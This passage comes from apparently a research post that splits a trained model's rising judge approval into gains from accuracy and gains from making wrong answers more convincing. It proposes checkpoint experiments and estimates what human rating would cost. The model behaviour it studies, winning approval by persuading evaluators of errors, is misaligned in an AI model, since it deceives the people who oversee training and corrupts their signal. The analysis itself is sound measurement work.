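| Training steps | a, p_t and p_f at the end | From accuracy | From more approval of correct answers | From more approval of errors | Total |
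|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 60%, 77%, 45% | +3.3 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +6.2 |
| 101–200 | 64%, 77%, 65% | +0.9 | 0 | +7.6 | +8.5 |
| 201–300 | 60%, 77%, 75% | −0.3 | 0 | +3.8 | +3.5 |

Approval rises fastest between steps 100 and 200, when nearly all the gain comes from more convincing errors. Accuracy is still rising then, so a developer who tracked only approval and accuracy might conclude that training was going well.

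Kenton and colleagues probably already have the data to calculate how often the judge approves correct answers and how often it approves wrong ones. They recorded the model's accuracy, its reward and the judge's correlation with the truth, which together determine both rates, apart from small penalties in the reward. In the earlier invented example, approval rises from 70% to 90% while accuracy stays at 70% and the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.3. About 12 of the 20 extra percentage points come from wrong answers.

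Even this record would not show how much training it takes to gain approval from each source. A model might gain little from accuracy simply because persuasion had already reduced how much approval accuracy adds. To measure the training needed, researchers could save the model at several points and train two copies from each. They would reward one copy for correct answers, which measures how fast accuracy can grow. They would have the other defend answers they assign, half of them wrong, and reward it for approval, so it could gain only by making right or wrong answers more convincing.

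Collecting the record with human raters would be feasible. Estimating each approval rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 ratings, so measuring both rates five times would take about 3,850. At three minutes per rating, that is a little over 190 hours, compared with the 150 hours Wen and colleagues spent on their whole human study.
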